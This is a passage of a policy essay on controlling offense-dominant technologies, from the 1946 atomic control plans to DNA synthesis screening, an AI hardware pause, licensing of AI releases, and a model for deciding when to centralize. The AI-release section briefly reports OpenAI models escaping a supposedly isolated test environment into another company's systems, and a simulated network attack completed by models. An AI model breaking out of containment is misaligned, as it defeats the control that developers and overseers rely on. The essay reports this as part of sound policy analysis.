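The first detailed plan of this kind dates from early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control, which turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. In about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report accepted that there was no adequate military defense against atomic weapons.

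They first looked for a way to make inspection work, and concluded that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with material it could lawfully own. A single uranium enrichment plant (which concentrates uranium-235, the type that can explode) might need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists and probably even students worked. Few capable people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fail to recognize a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

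Geology made atomic energy easier to control. Uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield an explosive, but only with uranium. Both occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, and neither had many commercial uses at the time. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

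They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material, and building the weapon.

| Only the international authority | Nations and companies, under license |
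|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Power reactors that run on "denatured" fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

Denatured fuel contained an additive that was supposed to make it unsuitable for bombs. The authority would have to make this fuel in its own reactors, which would also generate power. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If atomic power became widespread, the authority would therefore generate roughly half of it.

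The division makes violations much easier to recognize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 national plants may legally make nuclear fuel, and one secretly diverts some of it to a bomb. Audits that catch 90 per cent of diversions but wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest plants would produce about ten false accusations and probably one true one. If no national plant is legal, inspectors only have to show that a national plant exists. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of an unauthorized mine a "red light", whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

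The authority was to do research and development as well as policing, so that it would attract good scientists and learn of new dangers before anyone else. It would have almost no army and would instead spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize those on theirs. For example, if a seized plant could produce a bomb in twelve months and rivals responded within one month, the aggressor would be only a month ahead. The plan relied on a kind of deterrence rather than on a supreme power. But every host country would always be fairly close to having a bomb, and one that had prepared in secret could gain a longer lead.

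### Baruch's changes and the failure of the plan

Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, kept the division between dangerous and safe activities. In his speech of June 14, 1946 (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive), he also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

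Historians describe Baruch's changes differently. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* presents enforcement as his one major change. The consultants had left it out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, identify two more changes. Baruch shifted mining and refining toward private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would then have revealed secrets before the United States gave up much, and the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through with little loss.

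The change to mining weakened the partition. Once some private mines are lawful, inspectors must again work out whether a lawful mine is doing something unlawful, the problem international ownership was meant to remove.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to verify compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs.

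The Soviet position later softened, at least on paper. In November 1946, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On December 31, the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The prospect of a Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan's chances.

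Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Stalin had started a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb, and by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and thought Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up his. The quarrel over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed at the time, because the threat of war was the only real sanction against a great power, with or without a vote.

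The plan met the first three conditions unusually well but failed the fourth. It might not have needed a supreme power once it was running, but setting it up required the consent of the two strongest countries, which did not trust each other enough to give it. Zaidi and Dafoe rightly caution that this is a single case, shaped by the end of a terrible war.

### What the later inspection system kept

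The UN commission dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) says it implemented "partial measures". The agency does not own the world's uranium or run its enrichment plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to make nuclear weapons and let the agency's inspectors account for their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested bombs before 1967 may keep theirs.

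The nuclear inspection system keeps the 1946 idea that uranium and plutonium are easier to track than everyone who understands physics. Unlike the 1946 plan, it lets countries enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so enrichment alone is not a clear sign of a weapons program. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while its government ran a secret enrichment program. Enforcement is also weak. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

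Nevertheless, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom gives treaties and other efforts against proliferation part of the credit. So partial control of a scarce material seems able to slow the spread of a weapon without a world government. But such control has not disarmed the great powers, and countries without nuclear weapons have to accept a permanent double standard.

### Monitored DNA synthesis

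For biology, Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. He would add background checks in some laboratories, licenses for amateur biologists, and limits on access to some advanced instruments and information. He presents these measures as partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

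Harmful uses are harder to separate from harmless ones in biology than in the nuclear case. A researcher who wants a harmless enzyme and a plotter who wants a virus can use the same chemicals and machines, and only the genetic sequence they order differs. DNA synthesis providers therefore have to check each order, whereas the international atomic authority proposed in 1946 could have banned private uranium mines.

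DNA supply runs through a few companies only while ordering DNA is easier than making it. Cheap benchtop machines would let more people make their own, and some dangerous microbes exist in nature. A plotter might also split a sequence among three companies so that each saw only a harmless-looking fragment. The companies would have to compare orders to catch this, but a shared record of all DNA orders would be a tempting target for spies and industrial rivals.

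Enforcement depends on the least careful country. If the world had 50 providers and 49 screened perfectly, a plotter would only need to find the other one. Other countries could refuse to sell that provider machines and chemicals, which would be far easier than invading the country that hosts it and would work as long as the provider could not get them elsewhere.

### Inspections that reveal only what inspectors need

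Cryptography could reduce the conflict between checking orders and keeping them secret. A provider could publish a "commitment" to the record of each order, a short code that does not reveal the record but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Later, the provider could give a zero-knowledge proof that none of these records matched a list of dangerous sequences. A good design would also hide the list, which attackers could otherwise use as a guide.

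Physical inspections can work in a similar way. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on an "information barrier" for weapons plutonium, in which a detector would measure a sealed container but show the inspector only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, since the host might rig it to show green and the inspector might hide a recorder inside.

Legal procedure can also limit what inspectors see. Under the 1946 plan, if the authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it could have presented its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the evidence was good enough, that body would have asked the country to grant access.

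These methods could make countries more willing to accept inspection, which would help with the third condition. They do little for the second, because a proof about recorded orders does not cover DNA that people make at home.

### Buterin's pause for AI hardware

In *d/acc*, Buterin would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do, and would turn to hardware controls only if convinced that something stronger was needed. These controls are meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. To keep running, chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Because the signatures would cover all machines or none, a government would find it hard to exempt its own army, which it could do under an ordinary law.

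Machines already in use make the scheme harder to carry out than its ingredients and supply first suggest. It leaves out consumer computers, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity*. But a 99 per cent cut is possible only if machines without the chip supply less than 1 per cent of the total, and existing machines don't have it. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, today's machines would still make up a tenth of the total after more than three years, and a hundredth after nearly seven.

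Requiring all three signatures makes it much easier to stop the machines than to keep them running. That is useful in an emergency, since a rogue AI or an ambitious government would have to win over all three bodies to prevent a pause. It also makes accidents more likely. If each body independently failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one unintended shutdown in a year would be

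1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14 per cent

A grace period of a few weeks would remove most of this risk, but it would delay a deliberate pause by the same few weeks.

Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today. If the supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful as the laptop, the computing power needed for a given task falls about tenfold a year. A 90 per cent cut in available computing power would then offset one year of progress, and a 99 per cent cut would offset two. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The pause is therefore valuable only if people use it to build something more lasting, such as better defenses.

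### Approval before an AI release

Another option is to control the finished model instead of the hardware. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Later that year, members of Congress proposed several bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. None of the bills had become law by early December.

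Few companies can build the most advanced models, so the United States has only a few developers to license, but its licenses do not bind Chinese developers. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 with weights that anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Developers have since released stronger open models, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

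Approval at release also comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A rule about public release would not have covered that test. To prevent such incidents, regulators would have to oversee what companies do with their models internally, which is harder to observe than a release.

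Finally, a model's dangerous and useful parts are hard to separate. A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. When Anthropic withdrew its models, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning, including any who relied on them for defense. An approval system would do less of this harm if it gave defenders access while the regulator was still deciding.

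### How the designs compare

Fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosion, comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The "easy nukes" of Bostrom's thought experiment, which could be made from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, meet none of them. To control such weapons, an authority would have to search every home and regulate nearly every industry. Its powers would be close to those of the High-tech Panopticon, even though it would nominally control only one domain.

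| Technology or proposal | Separable ingredients? | Narrow supply point? | Observable violations? | Enforcement without supremacy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Mostly | Yes | Usually, because the plants are large | Against most states, but not great powers |
| "Easy nukes" | No | No | No | No |
| Monitored DNA synthesis | Only by checking sequences | For now | In recorded orders, but not in private laboratories | If nearly all countries with providers cooperate |
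| Buterin's hardware pause | Industrial machines, but not by purpose | For some years | Yes, for large data centers | If the countries that make chips agree |
| Approval before an AI release | No | Among leading companies, but not for open models | Public releases, but not internal use | Only over developers within the country's reach |

The conditions concern what goes into a weapon, not how much damage it does. A hydrogen bomb is far more destructive than a small homemade bomb but much easier to control. A narrow supply point often prevents small groups from getting a weapon, so the weapons that are easiest to control tend to be those that only states can build. Deterrence already offers some protection against states. This pattern is awkward for domain partition because control is most necessary, and usually hardest, where individuals can build the weapon and deterrence fails.

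Control of fissile material is still useful alongside deterrence because it helps keep the number of nuclear powers small and the weapons out of the hands of people whom nobody can deter. Without it, deterrence might not work.

### Objections and replies

General-purpose technologies have uses in many domains. Even uranium could be used for power as well as bombs, and AI has far more uses. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already spread throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that the nuclear supply chain looks easier to control without disrupting industry. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that laws go wrong when they treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because each comparison captures only part of what it does. A regulator would have the same difficulty classifying a general-purpose model under biology,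 computing or persuasion.

One reply is to control only a narrower ingredient, such as the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses or very large computing clusters. This is a good answer for viruses but only partly convincing for computing clusters. The same cluster might be used to design both vaccines and weapons, and Buterin's pause would stop both uses.

Classifications also go out of date. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's category of safe power reactors depended heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing in an additive intended to make fissile material unusable for weapons. Twelve days after the report came out, the State Department's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) carried a clarification by twelve leading scientists, including two of the report's authors. They warned that denaturing could not provide adequate safety on its own, and that if a country might already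 have a plant for removing the additive, it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay. Zaidi and Dafoe go further and say that making such material unusable for weapons is not technically possible.

AI rules can become outdated just as quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin points out that DeepSeek soon trained a leading model, V3, for only $6 million.

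A control can still work when forecasts are wrong if it covers something the technology requires. Barnard and colleagues saw no prospect of sustaining nuclear fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The bomb needed an ordinary atomic explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered it. Rules about necessary materials are therefore likely to last longer than rules about costs or particular techniques.

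Both the consultants and Baruch wanted the authority to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous, which would also let it enlarge its own powers. Its officials would expect to be blamed for a disaster but not much for research that never happened. If they reclassified 3 per cent of the remaining safe activities as dangerous every year and never returned any, the authority would control 78 per cent of the originally safe activities after fifty years. Barnard and colleagues saw this danger and urged that the authority take on no more than security required. They did not settle which changes would need the approval of individual nations, which would need only that of a UN body, and which the authority could make alone.

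A sensible rule would make central control harder to expand than to reduce. For instance, new restrictions could expire after a few years unless most countries renewed them, while the authority could lift restrictions by itself. This would slow its response to new dangers, so it might also need emergency powers that lasted a few months. Such rules do not remove the leverage that comes from controlling something everyone depends on. If hospitals, banks and factories all ran on industrial AI, three bodies that could switch it off would have power far beyond AI.

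The last objection is that policing one domain may require watching all of them. A secret laboratory can look like a brewery, and its money can pass through an ordinary bank. Even the 1946 plan gave the authority's geologists a right to return to any region in the light of new knowledge. But they would have been looking for ore, and could have ruled out more territory as their surveys went on. A bomb program also needs several large facilities, such as mines and enrichment plants, which would be hard for a government to hide. A room with a DNA machine needs no ore and no large facilities. Without a source of materials to control, inspectors have to watch people, whose activities extend into every other domain.

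### When mixed institutions make sense

If only some technologies favor offense, central control over those alone is justified when the weapons depend on a scarce ingredient and a large, visible industry, provided that the strongest countries consent or that others can contain those that refuse. Nuclear material meets these conditions imperfectly, but controlling it has still been worthwhile. Central control can reduce the total risk without perfectly controlling every dangerous domain. If two domains each carry an independent 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, eliminating one reduces the total yearly risk from 9.75 to 5 per cent. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how much money the central authority requires and how much it restricts freedom.

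Temporary control makes sense when a technology has only a few suppliers now but is likely to have more later. Suppose that screening DNA orders will remain effective for ten years and that installing clean air systems in most buildings will take eight. Screening could then protect people until the air systems are ready. If installation takes twenty years instead, there would be a ten-year gap, during which governments would be under pressure to extend control from DNA providers to everyone who might own a synthesis machine. Governments that adopt a temporary control should therefore also plan and fund the defense that will replace it.

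When the ingredients for a dangerous technology are everywhere and violations happen in private, an authority with narrow powers could not control it. In that case, the fact that only some technologies favor offense does not justify centralizing control over those alone. People would have to choose between much broader surveillance, better defenses, and living with the risk.

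## Choosing before the mature balance is known

Both conditionals depend on whether offense will dominate at technological maturity, which nobody can yet tell. Central control takes years to build, so people may have to decide on it before they know. A simple model shows how likely offense dominance would have to be to justify the risks of central control.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance that offense will dominate in a way that pluralism cannot survive. Let D be the loss if it does and nobody has established central control, and let T be the expected loss from central control itself, including tyranny, mistakes and lost freedom. If control works perfectly and the choice is between now and never, people should centralize when

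p × D > T

Setting D at 1 expresses every other loss as a fraction of the loss from devastation. If T is 0.3, the threshold for *p* is also 0.3. These numbers, like the others in the model, are only illustrative. Caplan guesses that a single world government would have a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting totalitarian one. That risk makes T at least 0.25 for someone who thinks the outcome as bad as devastation, but adds only 0.025 to T for someone who thinks it a tenth as bad.

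Pluralism becomes unsurvivable only if offense dominates, deterrence fails, and narrower controls are inadequate. If offense dominance has a 60 per cent chance, and each of the other two conditions has a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it, *p* is about 22 per cent. So a person can think offense will probably dominate and still put *p* below the threshold.

People can also wait until the balance is clear, and then centralize only if offense dominates. Let *s* be the chance that they succeed in time. The expected loss from waiting is

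p × [(1 − s)D + sT]

so centralizing at once is better only if

p > T / [(1 − s)D + sT]

With the same values for D and T, the threshold is about 0.46 if *s* is 0.5, and 0.81 if *s* is 0.9. Someone who thinks offense dominance is twice as likely as not could still reasonably wait if a late response were very likely to work.

Central control might also fail to prevent the disaster. Let *c* be the chance that it works when offense dominates, and assume that the loss is D when it doesn't. The threshold becomes

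T / [T + c(1 − s)(D − T)]

| Chance that control works (*c*) | No chance of centralizing later (*s* = 0) | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Unreliable control raises every threshold, because people get less protection for the same risk of tyranny. On the other hand, in the model, pluralism has no downside when defense dominates. That is too favorable to pluralism, because strong defenses can also protect a permanent tyranny.

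### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists have studied a similar choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that people can preserve or clear for farming. They know what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Clearing it is irreversible, while preserving it for now leaves both choices open. The quasi-option value is how much more it is worth to wait, learn and then choose than to commit now to the better of the two options.

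The same calculation works for central control. If *p* is 0.4, the loss is 0.3 from centralizing now and 0.4 from never centralizing. If *s* is 0.9, the loss from waiting is about 0.15, which is 0.15 less than from centralizing now. If *s* is 0.5, the loss from waiting is 0.26, only 0.04 less than from centralizing now. If *s* is 0.2, the loss from waiting is 0.34, which is worse than centralizing now.

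The OECD notes that delay has no value if it can't reduce the uncertainty. Here, people might wait for decades and learn a great deal about current weapons but little about the mature balance. The forest example also has only one irreversible choice. Central control is more like global warming, which has two, because people can't recover money they spend on unnecessary emissions controls and can't reverse the warming if they act too late.

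### How much warning there would be

Bostrom gives several reasons to think that *s* is low. In his example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and the following week a blogger looking for readers posts a way for anyone to use the result for mass destruction. The warning time could even be negative, so that controls would have to be in place before everyone could see the danger. This could happen if the evidence left room for denial, or if explaining the danger would teach people how to cause it.

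Obvious danger doesn't guarantee quick agreement, as the slow progress of nuclear disarmament showed. By Bostrom's estimate, the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so governments also had a financial reason to disarm.

A late response works only if several steps succeed in turn. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people would recognize the danger, a 50 per cent chance that governments would then agree, and a 70 per cent chance that they would finish building the system in time, *s* would be 28 per cent. The threshold for centralizing at once would then be 0.37, not much higher than if waiting were impossible.

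Preparation can improve these odds. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which limited the responsible chemicals, followed in September 1987. But industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and the protocol didn't require any country to admit foreign police. Preparations for enforcement have gone less well. Under the UN Charter, members are supposed to agree in advance which armed forces they will make available to the Security Council, but no country has concluded such an agreement.

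A system built in a panic might also be more dangerous than one built calmly. Bostrom suggests that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in quiet times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preempting a worse project during a crisis. If control established in a crisis has an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the threshold at *s* = 0.9 falls from 0.81 to 0.55. This is a serious argument for acting early, but it assumes that those who do so will be careful.

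### Surveillance on standby

A possible compromise is to build the surveillance system now but leave most of it switched off. Bostrom thinks this could protect the world against weapons that individuals can make, because the authorities could start intensive monitoring almost immediately. He also mentions a partial version of the High-tech Panopticon, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags.

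Bostrom quotes an objection from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey that law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when somebody less scrupulous came to power. He accepts that building such a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

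Someone other than the government might be the first to misuse a surveillance system. Around 2004, unknown intruders broke into Vodafone's mobile network in Greece, whose equipment included software for police wiretaps. According to *More on Greek Wiretapping*, a post on Schneier's blog, they bypassed the authorization system and redirected the calls of about 100 targets, including the prime minister, to 14 phones of their own. A later post, *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006), reports that Vodafone claimed not to have known that its equipment came with even the basic elements of the wiretapping software. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, by a co-author of a technical study of the case, says that proper logging and procedures were severely lacking. Better records might have exposed the intruders sooner, but the wiretapping software would still have been there for them to exploit.

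The model gives a rough idea of how safe a standby system would have to be. If the system raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.95 and *p* is 0.2, the expected loss from waiting falls from 0.13 to about 0.067. The system is then worthwhile only if the expected loss from its misuse is below 0.063. For someone who thinks its capture would be as bad as devastation, this means the chance of capture must be below about 6 per cent. If the chance of capture were one in a thousand each year, the cumulative chance would reach that limit after 65 years. A standby system is therefore easier to justify for a dangerous decade than permanently.

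It would also prepare for preventive policing but not for global governance. Bostrom observes that governments' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster than the world's ability to make governments cooperate.

### Has the balance ever shifted much?

History might at least help to estimate *p*. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that people who expect new technology to give attackers a huge advantage have the burden of proof. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberattacks. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend.

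His tentative explanation is that most attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. A technology that makes attack or defense easier may therefore leave the balance of power much as it was.

But the number of deaths is a poor measure of how easy attack is. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, points out that strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that, for military technology and organization, the historical record reverses the usual view that offensive advantages lead to war. If so, a flat death rate could hide large changes in the balance. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, while the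 four strongest groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 per cent.

Wars also differ so much in size that even a real trend would be hard to detect. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found their sizes consistent with a power law, in which a few events are far larger than the rest. If Americans' heights followed such a pattern with the same average as today, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimeters tall. Large wars were about half as frequent after 1940 as before. But when Clauset simulated a world in which the underlying risk never changed, 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The lower rate would have to continue for about another hundred years before statisticians could confidently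 call it a real change.

Even the choice of units affects whether war appears to have declined. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no noticeable decline in the severity of wars when it counts battle deaths. After adjusting for population growth, it finds that severe wars since 1945 have been about half as common as expected from earlier history. Clauset warns that dividing by world population assumes that violence grows in proportion to it. Under that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. His results do allow the conclusion that any change after 1945 in the process that produces wars between states was not dramatic, which partly supports Tabarrok.

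That is a reason to doubt predictions that a new weapon will soon transform war between states, but it has little bearing on the apocalyptic residual. Wei Dai replied to Tabarrok that a person who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen has nothing to defend, so the explanation for past stability doesn't apply. David Manheim added that if the explanation is right, people should worry more about biological weapons, because they are the exception.

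### Survivorship and adaptation

Historical data might also look reassuring because nobody would be alive to study the worst outcomes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, using the example of a planet where each generation faces some risk of a fatal volcanic eruption. The survivors could not have observed a fatal eruption in their past, but life having lasted so many generations is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare. The two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide if the record is long enough.

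Thomas's argument is convincing, and survivorship bias matters even less for devastation as Bostrom defines it, since a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave most people alive to record it. The short record is a bigger problem. If the risk of nuclear devastation had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been a 45 per cent chance of avoiding it for eighty years. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out in reply to Tabarrok that engineers could probably have built far more destructive nuclear weapons, including bombs designed to poison whole regions with radiation. Fewer than ten governments have been able to consider building them, so their absence is weak evidence about what thousands of people would do with similar power.

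In a later essay, Tabarrok compares fears of offense dominance to early-2000s predictions that civilization would collapse as oil ran out. The forecasters extrapolated the shortage but ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. Similarly, accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that cost less than losing its carriers. A new weapon will therefore cost a defender no more than the damage it would do if the defender were unprepared.

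This is a good reason not to estimate *p* by imagining tomorrow's weapons against today's defenses. But a president needs protection at one place at a time, whereas a pathogen threatens everyone. The argument also assumes that an affordable defense exists and that defenders survive long enough to install it. They may not, because, as O'Keefe notes, a temporary advantage is enough to eliminate an opponent permanently.

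Technological maturity has no precedent. After cannons defeated castle walls, engineers could still invent better ramparts, whereas at maturity there would be almost nothing left to invent. If attackers had the advantage over the best possible defenses, defenders could still spend more or move out of crowded cities, but no new discovery would rescue them. The centuries in which defenders adapted to new weapons are therefore better evidence about the next few decades than about the final balance.

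### Could people undo either choice?

A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so no outsider could dissolve it. It would end only if its leaders gave up power or lost control from within. Its founders could try to make it easier to dissolve, for instance by letting member states keep enough troops to resist it together. But those troops would also help a state that wanted to resist inspections, so this safeguard may leave the singleton too weak to provide security.

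Dangerous capabilities can be just as hard to recall. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." South Africa was able to dismantle the six nuclear weapons it had built, around 1990, because one government held all the bombs and material. Knowledge is harder to take back. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

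The threshold for centralizing now depends heavily on how easily centralization can be reversed. Suppose that people centralize now, later learn that defense dominates, and can then dissolve the center easily enough to cut its expected loss from 0.3 to 0.15. If *s* is 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.46 to 0.30. People who want to establish central control early therefore have the strongest reason to show how others could end it. If they can't, the case for waiting is stronger, as long as waiting doesn't let the weapon spread too widely to be brought back under control.

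### Changing the odds

The model treats *p* as fixed, but people can change it. Suppose that *p* and *s* are both 0.5. Centralizing at once then leads to a loss of 0.3, slightly less than the 0.325 from waiting. If research and better defenses could reduce *p* to 0.35, the loss from waiting would fall to about 0.23. It would then be worth giving up as much as 0.07, or 7 per cent of the loss from devastation, to get those defenses. This supports Buterin's view that people should try to change the balance as well as predict it.

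Money can't change what is physically possible, so spending more on filters and vaccines would not help if none could ever stop a certain pathogen. But pluralism's survival also depends on whether people install the defenses that physics allows, and spending affects that. Some research could increase *p* instead, as when scientists create a more dangerous virus to learn how to stop it. Better detection helps even if it leaves *p* unchanged, because earlier warning gives people more time to centralize. If better detection raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold for acting at once rises from 0.46 to 0.59.

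Governments could also limit the risk of central control by making its powers expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year, needs periodic renewal by Congress. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that collection would continue after the law lapsed, because a court authorizes it a year at a time and companies would have to comply until that authorization ran out. The government said that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on the program. An expiry date forces a debate, but officials who have come to depend on a power will look for ways to keep it, and the equipment remains after the law expires.

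A power can also lapse while the danger it addresses persists. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributes the lapse to Congress's failure to act, not to a decision that the program was no longer needed. For a system meant to stop a pandemic, a deadlocked legislature could be as dangerous as an overeager one. A short grace period could reduce this risk without making the power permanent.

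Governments could agree in advance on a trigger for using emergency powers, instead of granting the powers now and letting them expire. For example, they could promise to close private DNA synthesis services if two independent laboratories showed that amateurs could make a pandemic virus. Settling the terms early would save time in a crisis, and it is easier to agree on fair rules before anyone knows whom they will hurt. Buterin's pause for AI hardware would also prepare an emergency power before anyone needed it.

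It is hard to choose a signal that is both early and reliable. Consider a trigger that detects 90 per cent of cases of offense dominance but also goes off in 10 per cent of cases where defense dominates. If *p* was 0.2 beforehand, it rises to 0.69 when the trigger goes off. If *p* was only 0.05, it rises to 0.32, barely above the lowest threshold in the model. A single alarm should therefore lead to temporary and reversible measures, such as closing certain laboratories for a month, before anything as lasting as a world authority.

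Some measures are worth taking whether offense or defense eventually dominates. Bostrom recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks, improved air filters, stronger public health systems, checks on who buys dangerous biological materials, and protection for whistleblowers. Filters and outbreak monitoring still prevent ordinary disease if defense dominates, and they may slow an attack or reveal it sooner if offense does. Standby surveillance does not belong on this list, because in a defense-dominant world it would risk tyranny for much less benefit.

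Bostrom cautions that such limited measures might work only for a time. They also compete with one another for money. An air filter in a school pays for itself partly by reducing colds, so a government can justify it even if *p* is very small. Background checks on laboratory staff protect against a rarer danger and slow useful research, so the case for them depends more on *p*. Governments that can't agree on the probability of offense dominance can therefore start with filters and outbreak monitoring, which require the least agreement.
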